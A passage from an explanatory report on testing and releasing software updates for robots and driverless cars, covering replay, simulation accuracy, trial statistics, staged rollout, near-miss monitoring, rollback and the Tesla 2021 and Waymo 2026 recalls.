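A test suite also covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Kolhar considers structured test suites effective for robots that a person steers remotely or that imitate demonstrations, provided testers also deliberately go beyond the training examples. Kolhar argues that listing test cases fails for robots that learn by trial and error, because their range of possible behaviour is too large.

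### Replaying recordings

Engineers can also replay recordings from robots in service to both versions and compare the outputs. The recordings contain dirty lenses, low evening sun and crumpled labels that nobody would have thought to simulate. For the parcel network alone, replay is a fair test. A picture of a parcel is the same whichever network processes it, so people can mark the true edges in a sample of pictures and count each version's errors. (Shadow mode makes the same comparison on live data.)

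As with a recorded school-bus encounter, a replay of the whole robot is useful only until the new version would have acted differently, because the recording can't show how that action would have changed the situation. Suppose the old version waited at a crossing while a worker walked past, and the new version would have set off at one metre per second. Half a second later, the new version should be half a metre further on, but the recording still shows the view from where the old version stood. The recorded worker also keeps walking, though a real worker might stop or jump aside when the robot moved.

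Replay also hides small errors that accumulate. If the new version heads half a degree too far left, a real robot will be about 17 cm off its path after 20 metres. In a replay, every camera image comes from the old version's path, so the error starts again from zero with each image.

Even the old version's record can be hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's planner. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether the car needed to brake. To find out, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using data from before it began and a model of how other road users would have responded. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model and may not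 be definitive.

For such a reconstruction, the log must record the software version, synchronised sensor data and driving conditions at each decision, as well as the type of each failure. Braking for no reason and failing to brake for a pedestrian are both errors, but a log that records only "error" does not distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad show that reliability claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

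### Simulation and how well it predicts

In a simulator, the new version's actions change what it senses next, so its errors can accumulate as they would on a real floor. Engineers build the scene from physical models of shape, weight and friction, or use a world model trained on video. They can send a simulated worker into the robot's path thousands of times without risk to anyone. But a simulator omits or distorts some of reality. Glossy film reflects light and slides against rubber fingertips in ways that are hard to model, so a simulator may be least reliable on the parcels that prompted the update.

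Recent studies report close agreement between simulated and real results. Most measure this with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the two sets of results, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight robot policies in a learned simulator and compared their scores with a leaderboard based on real robots. It found r = 0.989 after 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and r rose with the number of trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) found r = 0.91 across three tasks.

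Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. A simulator that gave every policy half its real success rate would have an r of 1. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on the real robot. A maker that requires 95% success in such a simulator may therefore release a robot that succeeds less often. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that simulated success followed the real trend during training even where the absolute rates differed. In one task, both peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000. A simulator is therefore useful for choosing which version to try on hardware.

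Two further measures cover what r leaves out. The mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) applies to a surgical robot, is the average of simulated minus real success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, researchers find the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They then average these differences over all policies, so zero is best.

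A simulator can score excellently on all three measures and still produce the wrong result for an update. This invented example includes the baseline, the new version and four other policies of very different quality.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 93% |
| Simulated success | 12% | 33% | 52% | 74% | 95% | 92% |

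A maker that relied on this simulator would reject the better version, even though the correlation is 0.998, the rank violation is 0.01 and the average bias is 2.5 points. The correlation is high mainly because the simulator separates bad policies from good ones, which is much easier than separating two good versions.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports paired tests, in which a real arm and its simulated copy handled the same object from the same starting position. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and tested on about 120 objects, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72. For π0, a general robot model, it was 0.59 with four starting positions. Without the hardest position, the correlation for π0 fell to about −0.05. The simulator had predicted that the hardest position would cause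 trouble, but could not predict the smaller differences among the other results.

They also developed a way to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. It estimates real performance as

(average score in all simulated trials) + (average of real minus simulated score in the paired trials).

Suppose the parcel robot succeeds in 96% of 1,000 simulated trials, and in 60 paired trials it succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality. Subtracting the 5-point gap from 96% gives a corrected estimate of 91%. The extra simulation helps only if the difference between paired scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5.

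The method saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise result when the correlation was 0.72, over 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was near zero. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials for π0, but their main method stopped improving within the first 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

Badithela and colleagues also note that the gap between simulation and reality can vary with the policy. A simulator checked against the baseline may therefore be less accurate for the new version, so a few paired trials with the new version are worth running. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results in scenes the policies had not seen before, after every policy had received 1,000 steps of extra training on data that included simulated scenes. This extra training is reasonable for ranking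 policies, but in a release test it would mean that the network in the simulator is not the one that will run on the robots.

### Real hardware and supervised trials

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the new version runs on the robot's own computer and motor controllers, while a simulator supplies the sensor signals. This exposes faults that do not appear on a powerful desktop computer, such as late results, full memory, overheating and components that start in the wrong order. Engineers can also cut the power or unplug a camera at the worst moment and repeat the test exactly.

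Long runs matter here because a rare delay has little effect on an average. Suppose the parcel robot's control loop runs 100 times a second and the new network delivers its result late once in 100,000 cycles, or about once every 17 minutes. A ten-minute demonstration would have a 55% chance of including no late results, whereas an eight-hour run would include about 29. The signals still come from a simulator, so this kind of rig cannot test how a parcel slips or how a worn joint responds.

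Supervised trials on a closed site add physical contact, wear and people. Engineers could test the parcel robot in a mock warehouse with real shelves, padded dummies, trained staff and a supervisor with an emergency stop. They can alternate between the baseline and the new version so that changes in daylight, battery charge and wear affect both equally. They should choose the parcels and starting positions at random beforehand, because a tester might otherwise unconsciously give the new version easier jobs.

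The main weakness of such trials is that the people in them know about the robot. Trained staff keep their distance and don't run round corners with a trolley while looking at a phone. The supervisor also hides some failures by stopping the robot before they happen. As with the monitor that brakes a car, the recording does not show what would have happened without the intervention, so a day with no collisions but six emergency stops does not show that the robot behaved safely. Kolhar recommends recording and reviewing every human intervention as a possible sign of a weak point in the policy.

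### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new version fetches 300 parcels on the closed site without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1%. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

3/n.

The 300 clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a robot that handles 400 parcels a day, that could still mean up to about four failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

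The rule assumes that trials are independent, and trials of robots seldom are. If testers try 30 parcels ten times each, and the robot either always succeeds or always fails with a given parcel, they have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 10%. Decisions made within the same second are even less independent. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independence approximate at best for a driverless car's successive decisions.

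Comparing two versions takes more trials than most people expect. To tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal versions (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Telling 96% from 93% takes about 900 trials per version. At two minutes a trial, the two versions together need 60 hours of robot time. A gap of five points, between 98% and 93%, needs only about 270 trials per version, while a gap of one point, between 94% and 93%, needs about 9,500.

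Simulation can reduce the number of runs needed, because both versions can start from the same situations. If the new version succeeds where the baseline failed in 3.5% of all situations, and fails where the baseline succeeded in 0.5%, about 350 pairs of runs are enough to detect the gain of three percentage points. If those figures are 5% and 2%, the gain is the same but the test needs about 610 pairs. Pairing helps most when an update changes few results.

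Finding no significant difference does not show that an update is safe. With 50 trials per version, a real drop from 96% to 93% would show up as significant no more than about one time in ten. A gate for safety should instead require evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin. If both versions truly succeed 95% of the time, ruling out a drop of more than three points takes about 650 trials per version, and ruling out a drop of more than one point takes about 5,900. (These figures allow a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and give an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good.)

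### Checking results along the way

Trials on real robots finish one at a time, so testers tend to check the score as they go and stop when the result seems clear. This makes false findings much more likely. At a 5% significance level, a tester who compares two equally good versions and checks the result once will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. A tester who checks ten times at equal intervals during the planned trials, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find one about 19% of the time, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Adding more trials after a disappointing result also makes false findings more likely. Stopping because the robot has done something dangerous is always right, since the team is not claiming a success.

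Sequential tests allow repeated checks by demanding stronger evidence at each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false finding, say 500 trials per policy and 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over 500 steps, each consisting of one trial of each policy. For each step, a computer works out in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping. It includes as many as it can while keeping the accumulated risk within the allowance for that step, whatever success rate two equal policies might share. After each pair of trials, the tester only has to look up whether to stop.

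Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two earlier sequential tests. Lai's test relies on an approximation that works best with many trials, while SAVI (safe, anytime-valid inference) remains valid however long the testing continues. The table shows how many trials per policy each test needed. The first three tasks used real robots, and the others used a simulator.

| Task | Success rates compared | Trials run | STEP | SAVI | Lai |
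|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision | no decision | no decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 | 192 | 125 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 | 417 |

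Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for the other two tests, a saving of more than 160 trials and up to 32%. The cube task, where success was rare, accounts for all of the saving over Lai's test and about two thirds of the saving over SAVI. The aubergine task accounts for the rest of the saving over SAVI. Where the gap was wide, the three tests performed about equally well, and all of them needed far fewer trials than planned.

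The carrot task, which is the closest to an ordinary update, compared one policy under two conditions that differed only in how often other objects lay nearby. The results differed by nine points, but 100 trials under each condition were too few for any test to establish whether the difference was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that it would take about 500, roughly ten times what robot researchers normally run. When there are too few trials, STEP returns no decision. This is more useful than a guess, but a release team still has to choose between running more trials and keeping the baseline.

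STEP handles only success-or-failure results, so a dropped parcel and a crushed hand would count as the same failure unless the team tests for each separately. Like the 3/n rule, it also assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions represent real use.

### Rare, severe failures

Trials of this kind can show that the parcel robot drops fewer parcels. Injuries should be so rare that they may never occur in testing, whether or not the new version makes them more likely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), two researchers in software reliability, set out the problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose that software has run for t₀ hours without failing and that the assessor has no other knowledge of it. They calculate the chance of surviving another t hours as

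t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore justify an even bet on another thousand, and little more.

By this argument, the parcel robot's maker can learn little before release. Ten test robots working 20 hours a day for 30 days give 6,000 hours. If they have no severe failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below one in 2,000 hours. But a thousand robots working 16 hours a day run for 16,000 hours a day, so a rate just under that bound would mean nearly eight severe failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million hours, the maker would need 30 million hours without a severe failure. The whole fleet would take about five years to run that long, and nobody could change the software during that time.

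Civil aircraft have a stricter target: a critical system must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this target reasonable. It corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But showing by testing alone that a system meets the target would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years with a single aircraft.

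Finding and repairing faults during testing does not close this gap, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to rule this out by observation is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

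A good record with earlier releases gives only a little assurance about the next one. If a method of development has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten sound releases, a maker could expect the eleventh to be sound with a probability of 92%. This estimate assumes that the releases are alike, which is doubtful when one corrects a label and the next replaces a network.

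In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but denied that it set a fixed limit for all software. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges the results were correct. Some engineers had responded to their work by wanting to abandon probabilities for software altogether, while others had cited it to defend approving aircraft software without proof of the required safety. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both responses. They had argued earlier that if nobody can demonstrate the required safety in advance, society can either refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk at first, and that this choice is political.

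The main reply is that a new version is seldom entirely new, so its predecessor's record should count as some evidence of its safety. Littlewood and Strigini themselves worked on this reply with two colleagues in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version "thought to be better". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites that paper. Salako and Muhammad describe later methods that use safe operation before a change as evidence about the version after it. Some of these methods require grounds for believing that the change was an improvement, and others use prior confidence that the software contains no faults. The earlier evidence helps most when the new version has little operating time of its own.

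Suppose the baseline has run for millions of hours without a severe failure, engineers are 90% sure that the update adds no new severe fault, and the new version then runs for 3,000 hours without a problem. If a new fault would cause a severe failure once in 1,000 hours, the probability that it exists falls from 10% to about 0.6%, because it would very likely have appeared by then. If it would cause one only every 100,000 hours, the probability falls only to 9.7%. In a fleet that runs for 16,000 hours a day, that rarer fault would injure someone about once a week. The baseline's record and the 3,000 hours of testing together make a common new fault unlikely, but confidence that there is no rare one still depends almost entirely on the engineers' initial 90% estimate.

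Supporters and critics of the reply disagree about that figure. A maker can justify it by citing its record of past releases, a small and readable change, or an impact analysis that finds few dependencies. But the school-bus fault came from a release by a maker that already had a record of millions of miles, and retraining a network produces no readable change to inspect.

Dividing the evidence by situation makes the reply stronger. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for driverless cars, estimates a separate probability of failure for each kind of situation and updates it as evidence arrives. If the parcel robot's evidence were divided this way, its record of driving down empty aisles could still count after an update that affects only its handling of parcels, but its record of driving past parcels on the floor could not, because the base uses the retrained network there.

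Engineers can also test a known danger far more often than it occurs in use. If a worker steps out from behind a pallet on one trip in 10,000, waiting for this to happen would take years, but a test team can stage it 1,000 times with a dummy. If the robot stops every time, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in such encounters, or about three failures in ten million trips. This limit is far lower than ordinary trials could establish. It holds only if the dummy moves as people do and the estimate of how often workers step out is correct, and the method covers only dangers that somebody has listed.

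## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some rare faults will appear only in ordinary use, however thorough the tests before release. A maker can limit how many robots have the new version when that happens by releasing it in stages. The maker first gives the new version more control, then installs it on more robots, one step at a time, and checks for problems before each further step.

### From shadow mode to the whole fleet

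The table shows a typical sequence for a fleet of 2,000 robots. The figures in the gates are invented.

| Stage | What controls the robots | Example of a gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The old version, while the new one only computes what it would do | Engineers have reviewed every disagreement near a person over 20,000 robot-hours |
| Supervised use | The new version, with a person ready to stop the robot | Engineers have explained every intervention, and no contact exceeded the force limit |
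| Canary release | The new version on 20 robots, without constant supervision | 3,000 robot-hours pass without a severe event or a rise in near misses |
| Wider release | The new version on 200 robots, then on all 2,000 | The 200 robots meet the same limits over 30,000 robot-hours |

Shadow mode puts nobody at risk from the new version's decisions, so a maker can run it on the whole fleet. If 2,000 robots work 10 hours a day, a situation that arises once in 10,000 robot-hours will come up about twice a day. But if the two versions disagree once an hour on each robot, the fleet will also produce 20,000 disagreements a day, which would take 667 hours to review at two minutes each. Engineers therefore have to sort them by possible harm, and might first review those in which a person stood within two metres of the robot.

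Shadow mode has the same limitation as replayed recordings, because the robot's surroundings respond only to the old version. If a new way of grasping would fail after the fingers touch the parcel, shadow mode will not show it. Running two versions on one computer can also delay the old one, which is still moving the robot. Running the new version on a separate processor avoids this, but then the test doesn't show whether it will finish its calculations on time on the robot's normal computer.

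In supervised use, the new version controls the robot in a real workplace. The supervisor can prevent harm only if it develops slowly enough for them to react. If an arm moves at one metre per second and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the arm travels 1.5 metres before the stop command. Engineers therefore usually have to lower the robot's speed at this stage, so they do not yet have evidence of how it behaves at full speed.

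A gate needs a measurement, a limit, a minimum period of operation and a named person who can stop the release. Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, gives the example of a gate that requires 95% of a program's processing cycles to finish within their time budget and restarts to stay at their usual rate. Sanghi, an engineer who works on industrial driverless vehicles, describes from practice how a change can work correctly but use up spare processing time. Components on some hardware then drop out or restart at moments that look random across a fleet. The article is an opinion piece without failure data, but the mechanism is plausible, and a test that checks only outputs would miss it.

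The team should set the limits for moving to the next stage before it sees any results, since people who have worked on an update for months can find a reason to excuse almost any bad figure. Missing data should also delay the next stage, because a robot whose computer crashes may send no log, and a program that counts only reported faults would count none for that robot.

### How many robots, and for how long

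Suppose an update contains a fault that occurs once per 1,000 robot-hours. If events are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in H robot-hours is

1 − e^(−H/1000).

Twenty robots working 10 hours a day accumulate 200 robot-hours a day. The chance that at least one of them has shown the fault is 18% after the first day and reaches 95% after 15 days.

| Robots with the new version | Expected events per day | Chance of an event on day one | Operation needed for a 95% chance |
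|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 15 days |
| 200 | 2 | 86% | 1.5 days |
| 2,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 hours |

Releasing to all 2,000 robots at once would reveal the fault within hours but cause about 20 events on the first day. With 20 robots, the first event takes five days to appear on average, and if the team stops the release then, the fault will have caused only one event. The 3/n rule for tests before release also applies to a period without events, so 15 days without one with the 20 robots show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000 hours.

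A fault that occurs once per 100,000 robot-hours would have only a 3% chance of appearing during those 15 days, but it would occur about once every five days in the full fleet. The release therefore has further steps after the canary stage, and monitoring has to continue after the last step.

The calculation assumes that staff recognise and report every event. If they report only one in four, the 20 robots need 60 days instead of 15. It also assumes that the canary robots resemble the rest of the fleet. Suppose the fault affects only the 10% of robots that have an older camera. A random group of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none of them. If it contains two, they need 150 days to reveal the fault with 95% probability, whereas the 200 such robots in the full fleet would produce two events a day. Makers should therefore include each hardware type, site and kind of work in the canary group,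 rather than just the robots nearest the engineers. Even then, robots with rare configurations may run for too few hours to reveal a fault.

If an update repairs a dangerous fault, a 15-day canary release leaves 1,980 robots with the fault, and they will produce almost 300 events in that time. The maker can shorten the canary stage and accept less evidence about the repair, or stop the robots from doing the dangerous task until the repair has passed. Sanghi recommends saving the longest sequence for changes that affect safety and using a shorter canary period for low-risk ones, which requires an impact analysis good enough to tell them apart.

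### Monitoring by version

A fleet-wide average can hide a faulty canary group. Suppose each robot works 10 hours a day and has one near miss (such as a hard stop within half a metre of a person) per 200 hours. A fleet of 2,000 then has about 100 near misses a day, give or take about 10 by chance. If an update triples the rate on the 20 canary robots, the daily total rises from 100 to 102, which is too small a change to notice against that variation. Counting near misses separately for each software version would show the canary group's rise from about one a day to three.

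Every log entry must include the versions of the robot's software, models, settings and maps, as well as its hardware type. Sanghi adds that the maker must know which robots were eligible for an update and which ones installed it. A robot that has downloaded a new program but not yet restarted still behaves as it did under the old version.

The best comparison for updated robots is a group of similar robots that keep the old version at the same sites on the same days. If a warehouse gets busier, both groups will have more near misses, but the difference between them will still reflect the update.

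Makers use near misses because injuries are too rare to guide a release. If there are 100 near misses for every injury, engineers can get an answer about 100 times sooner by counting near misses. But an update can change that ratio. A version that brakes later will make fewer hard stops and may hit more people, so a falling count can be a bad sign. An update can also change the count without changing the danger. If the robot uses a retrained network to measure its distance from people, and the network overestimates that distance by 10 cm, some near misses will not be logged. Engineers can avoid this by using the same program, unchanged by the update, to calculate near misses from both versions' raw sensor data.

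### A cumulative-sum alarm

Daily counts vary so much by chance that a single bad day proves little, while a moderate rise over several days is easy to overlook. A cumulative-sum alarm, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k).

Here x_t is the number of near misses on day t, and k is an allowance that the alarm subtracts every day. S starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a month with few near misses doesn't offset a later increase and hide a fault. The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h.

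The 20 canary robots normally have one near miss a day between them, and engineers want to detect a rise to three. The best allowance for counts of this kind is (3 − 1)/ln(3/1), or about 1.8, which they might round to 2. If h = 5 and the first five days bring 4, 2, 3, 1 and 5 near misses, the daily values of S are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 5, so the alarm goes off on the fifth day. The simpler rule in the last column of the table, which raises an alarm when six near misses occur in one day, would not have raised one by then.

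| True rate | Average time to an alarm with the cumulative sum | With a limit of six in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a day (no change) | 1,900 days | 1,700 days |
| 2 a day | 20 days | 60 days |
| 3 a day | 5 days | 12 days |

The two rules have about the same low rate of false alarms, but the cumulative sum takes less than half as long to detect a real rise. A lower h would speed up detection but produce more false alarms. If the number of working hours varies, k has to vary in proportion, or a quiet weekend will cancel the evidence from a bad week.

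These averages assume that near misses are independent. If one blocked aisle makes ten robots stop hard, the alarm will go off at once, although the robots have met only one difficult situation. Engineers can count such a cluster as one event when estimating how often the situation arises, but they should still respond quickly, because ten robots making the same mistake in the same place may mean that every robot with that version will make it there. They should not rely on this kind of alarm for severe events, since one serious injury is enough to pause a release, whatever the value of the sum.

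### Tesla's 10.3 update of October 2021

Tesla's 10.3 update shows how a limited release can reduce the number of vehicles a fault affects. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent the update to owners in the early-access group for its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise. Tesla's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which lists the update by its firmware number, 2021.36.5.2.

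The update broke the communication between two chips in the car's computer, but only when the car woke from either of two standby modes in which one chip sleeps. The networks that process video on that chip then ran less regularly than they should. When other vehicles were nearby, the car could calculate a negative speed for them, which could set off a false collision warning or automatic emergency braking. If the car braked for no reason, a vehicle behind could run into it.

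Owners began reporting the problem on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault and had found the cause. They tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Once cars had installed it, Tesla switched their safety features back on. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a recall. It had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

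Being able to reproduce the fault probably mattered as much as responding quickly. Engineers who can trigger a fault at will can check directly that a repair removes it. If a fault appears only by chance, it may not show up in a night of testing even if the repair has failed.

The recall covers 11,728 cars, so the group was small only by a car maker's standards. There was about one report for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 100 cars would have had about a 28% chance of producing at least one report in the same two days. A group of 1,000 would have had about a 96% chance, so it would probably have revealed the fault with a twelfth as many cars at risk. Tesla learned of the problem from its customers and does not say whether its own monitoring had detected the false braking.

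Switching off emergency braking as a stopgap carried its own risk, because the car would not brake for a real obstacle if its driver failed to react. That risk may be acceptable for a day with an attentive driver, but a robot with no driver may have no function that can safely be switched off.

### When rollback fails

A rollback restores the tested behaviour only if everything else that affects what the robot does is also as it was before the update. A common problem is that the update has changed how the robot's memory is stored. Suppose an update starts storing gripping forces as a percentage of the gripper's maximum instead of in newtons. For a gripper with a maximum of 40 newtons, a force of 20 newtons is then stored as 50. If the maker restores only the program, the old version will read that as 50 newtons. Restoring a copy of the memory saved before the update prevents this, but it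 also erases what the robot has learned since, such as the new position of a shelf.

A hardware change can make the old program unusable. If a technician has fitted a new camera that only the new version supports, the maker would have to send someone to refit the old camera before restoring the old program. Changes to the low-level program in a motor or sensor may also be hard to reverse remotely, and the old main program may expect different signals from that part.

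Many robots have several computers, and an update or rollback can succeed on one and fail on another. The robot then runs a mixture that nobody has tested. The same problem arises between robots. Suppose the old version gives way to traffic from the left and the new version to traffic from the right. At some crossings, a robot with each version will wait for the other indefinitely, and at others both will go. If a share f of the fleet has the new version and robots meet at random, the share of meetings between different versions is

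2f(1 − f).

If two robots from the fleet meet at random, the chance that they have different versions is about 2% when 1% of the fleet has the update and 50% when half has it. Mixed pairs are therefore most common in the middle of a release, and a rollback from the full fleet has to pass through that point again. A maker can reduce the problem by updating one warehouse at a time, so that robots that meet have the same version.

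Finally, the old version may have a serious defect that the update was meant to repair. Sanghi notes that a corrective update is sometimes better than rolling back, and that teams should define in advance when to use each. A corrective update needs its own tests because it is also a new version, and one that engineers have written in a hurry. If neither version is safe in a particular situation, the robots can avoid that situation only if they can identify it. Otherwise, the operator has to withdraw them from a whole road or building.

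Teams can find many of these problems by doing a rollback during the canary stage, after the robots have worked long enough to change their stored data. Each robot should be parked and carrying no load when it is rolled back. Some robots will be out of radio contact, and the maker needs a rule for what they do until they reconnect.

### A simulated test of staged upgrades

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested this kind of procedure on a simulated robot arm whose skills were separate modules. They offered the arm new versions of these modules in six rounds, and deliberately introduced faults into some of them. They repeated the sequence 15 times with different random seeds.

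Each new version had to pass four checks:

- Interface: the robot's planner can still call the module.
- Policy: the rules that limit the robot's actions still restrict the new version sufficiently.
- Behaviour: the new version doesn't introduce unsafe or unwanted changes in what the robot does.
- Recovery: the stop, fallback and rollback procedures still work.

The version then went through an isolated test, shadow mode, a gate and monitoring after activation. The recovery check is unusual because it tests, before engineers make a change, whether they could reverse it. For comparison, the researchers also had the robot install every new version immediately.

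Immediate installation gave an average task success of 72.9%, but by the sixth round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the staged procedure, success was 5.5 percentage points lower, at 67.4%, but there were no unsafe activations in any round. Qin and colleagues also report that 40% of regressions showed up only in shadow mode, not in the isolated test. When a module's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

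The rollback result is the most useful warning, because about one rollback in five failed even in a simulator, where nobody can unplug a cable or replace a camera. The result for unsafe activations needs more caution. The four faults the researchers list (changed interfaces, excessive permissions, unsafe behaviour and weakened recovery) correspond exactly to the four checks, so a fifth kind of fault might have passed all of them. Fifteen sequences without an unsafe activation are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18% per sequence, at 95% confidence.

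The 40% figure depends on how the team built its isolated test and its simulated "live" environment. A more realistic isolated test would have left fewer regressions for shadow mode to catch. The study therefore supports using both stages but doesn't predict how many regressions either will catch on a real robot.

### Waymo's freeway recalls of 2026

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. This changed the cars' operating domain, and Waymo's engineers expected new situations. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, noted that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ there. Within a year, both construction and police activity had led to restrictions.

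Waymo gives the spring dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn counts come from its November filing, as summarised in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's article *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five cars do the same |
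| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until new operating measures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving until Waymo has found and dealt with the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing the remedy |
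| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the remedy |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo limits where cars may drive, to keep them away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a construction zone marked with cones |
| 10–11 November | Waymo adds further restrictions |
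| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed freeway lanes |

The 13 spring events happened on just three days. Waymo does not say whether the cars on each day met the same closure, but that would be the simplest explanation. Cars with the same software can pass the same cones one after another and all make the same mistake before any engineer has studied the first mistake. Thirteen is a minimum, because Waymo says it also considered "other events" that it does not list.

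In the June filing, Waymo gives two causes for the defect, which could act separately or together. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway and enter the closed lane to do so. The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight and made cars slow down when they detected they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned construction and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

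In the filing, Waymo says its return to freeways began on 25 June, but press accounts put it later. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates it to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) specifies 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The later date may refer to rides for paying passengers, which would make the accounts compatible, but neither press account mentions this distinction.

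The date of the June recall also differs between documents. NHTSA acknowledged a report dated 12 June, but a version of the filing that NHTSA published is dated 17 June and still describes the remedy as yet to be deployed. According to the amended version of 2 July, installation had begun on 16 June.

### What the return had shown

Waymo was still installing the released remedy when cars began to return, and no recalled vehicle had carried it for more than nine days. It is unclear from the filing whether the first cars to return already had the update. The filing describes what the remedy changes but gives no test results, such as how many closures cars had passed correctly in simulation or with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo may have such results, but the public record of the return contains only the company's judgement that the remedy was good enough.

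The first listed autumn event came no earlier than 1 October, at least 14 weeks after 25 June. This is some evidence of improvement, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how many closures the cars met. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes would require about 3,000 encounters without an entry, across many different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles. If the cars returned to one city first, as the press account suggests, they initially met a narrower variety of closures.

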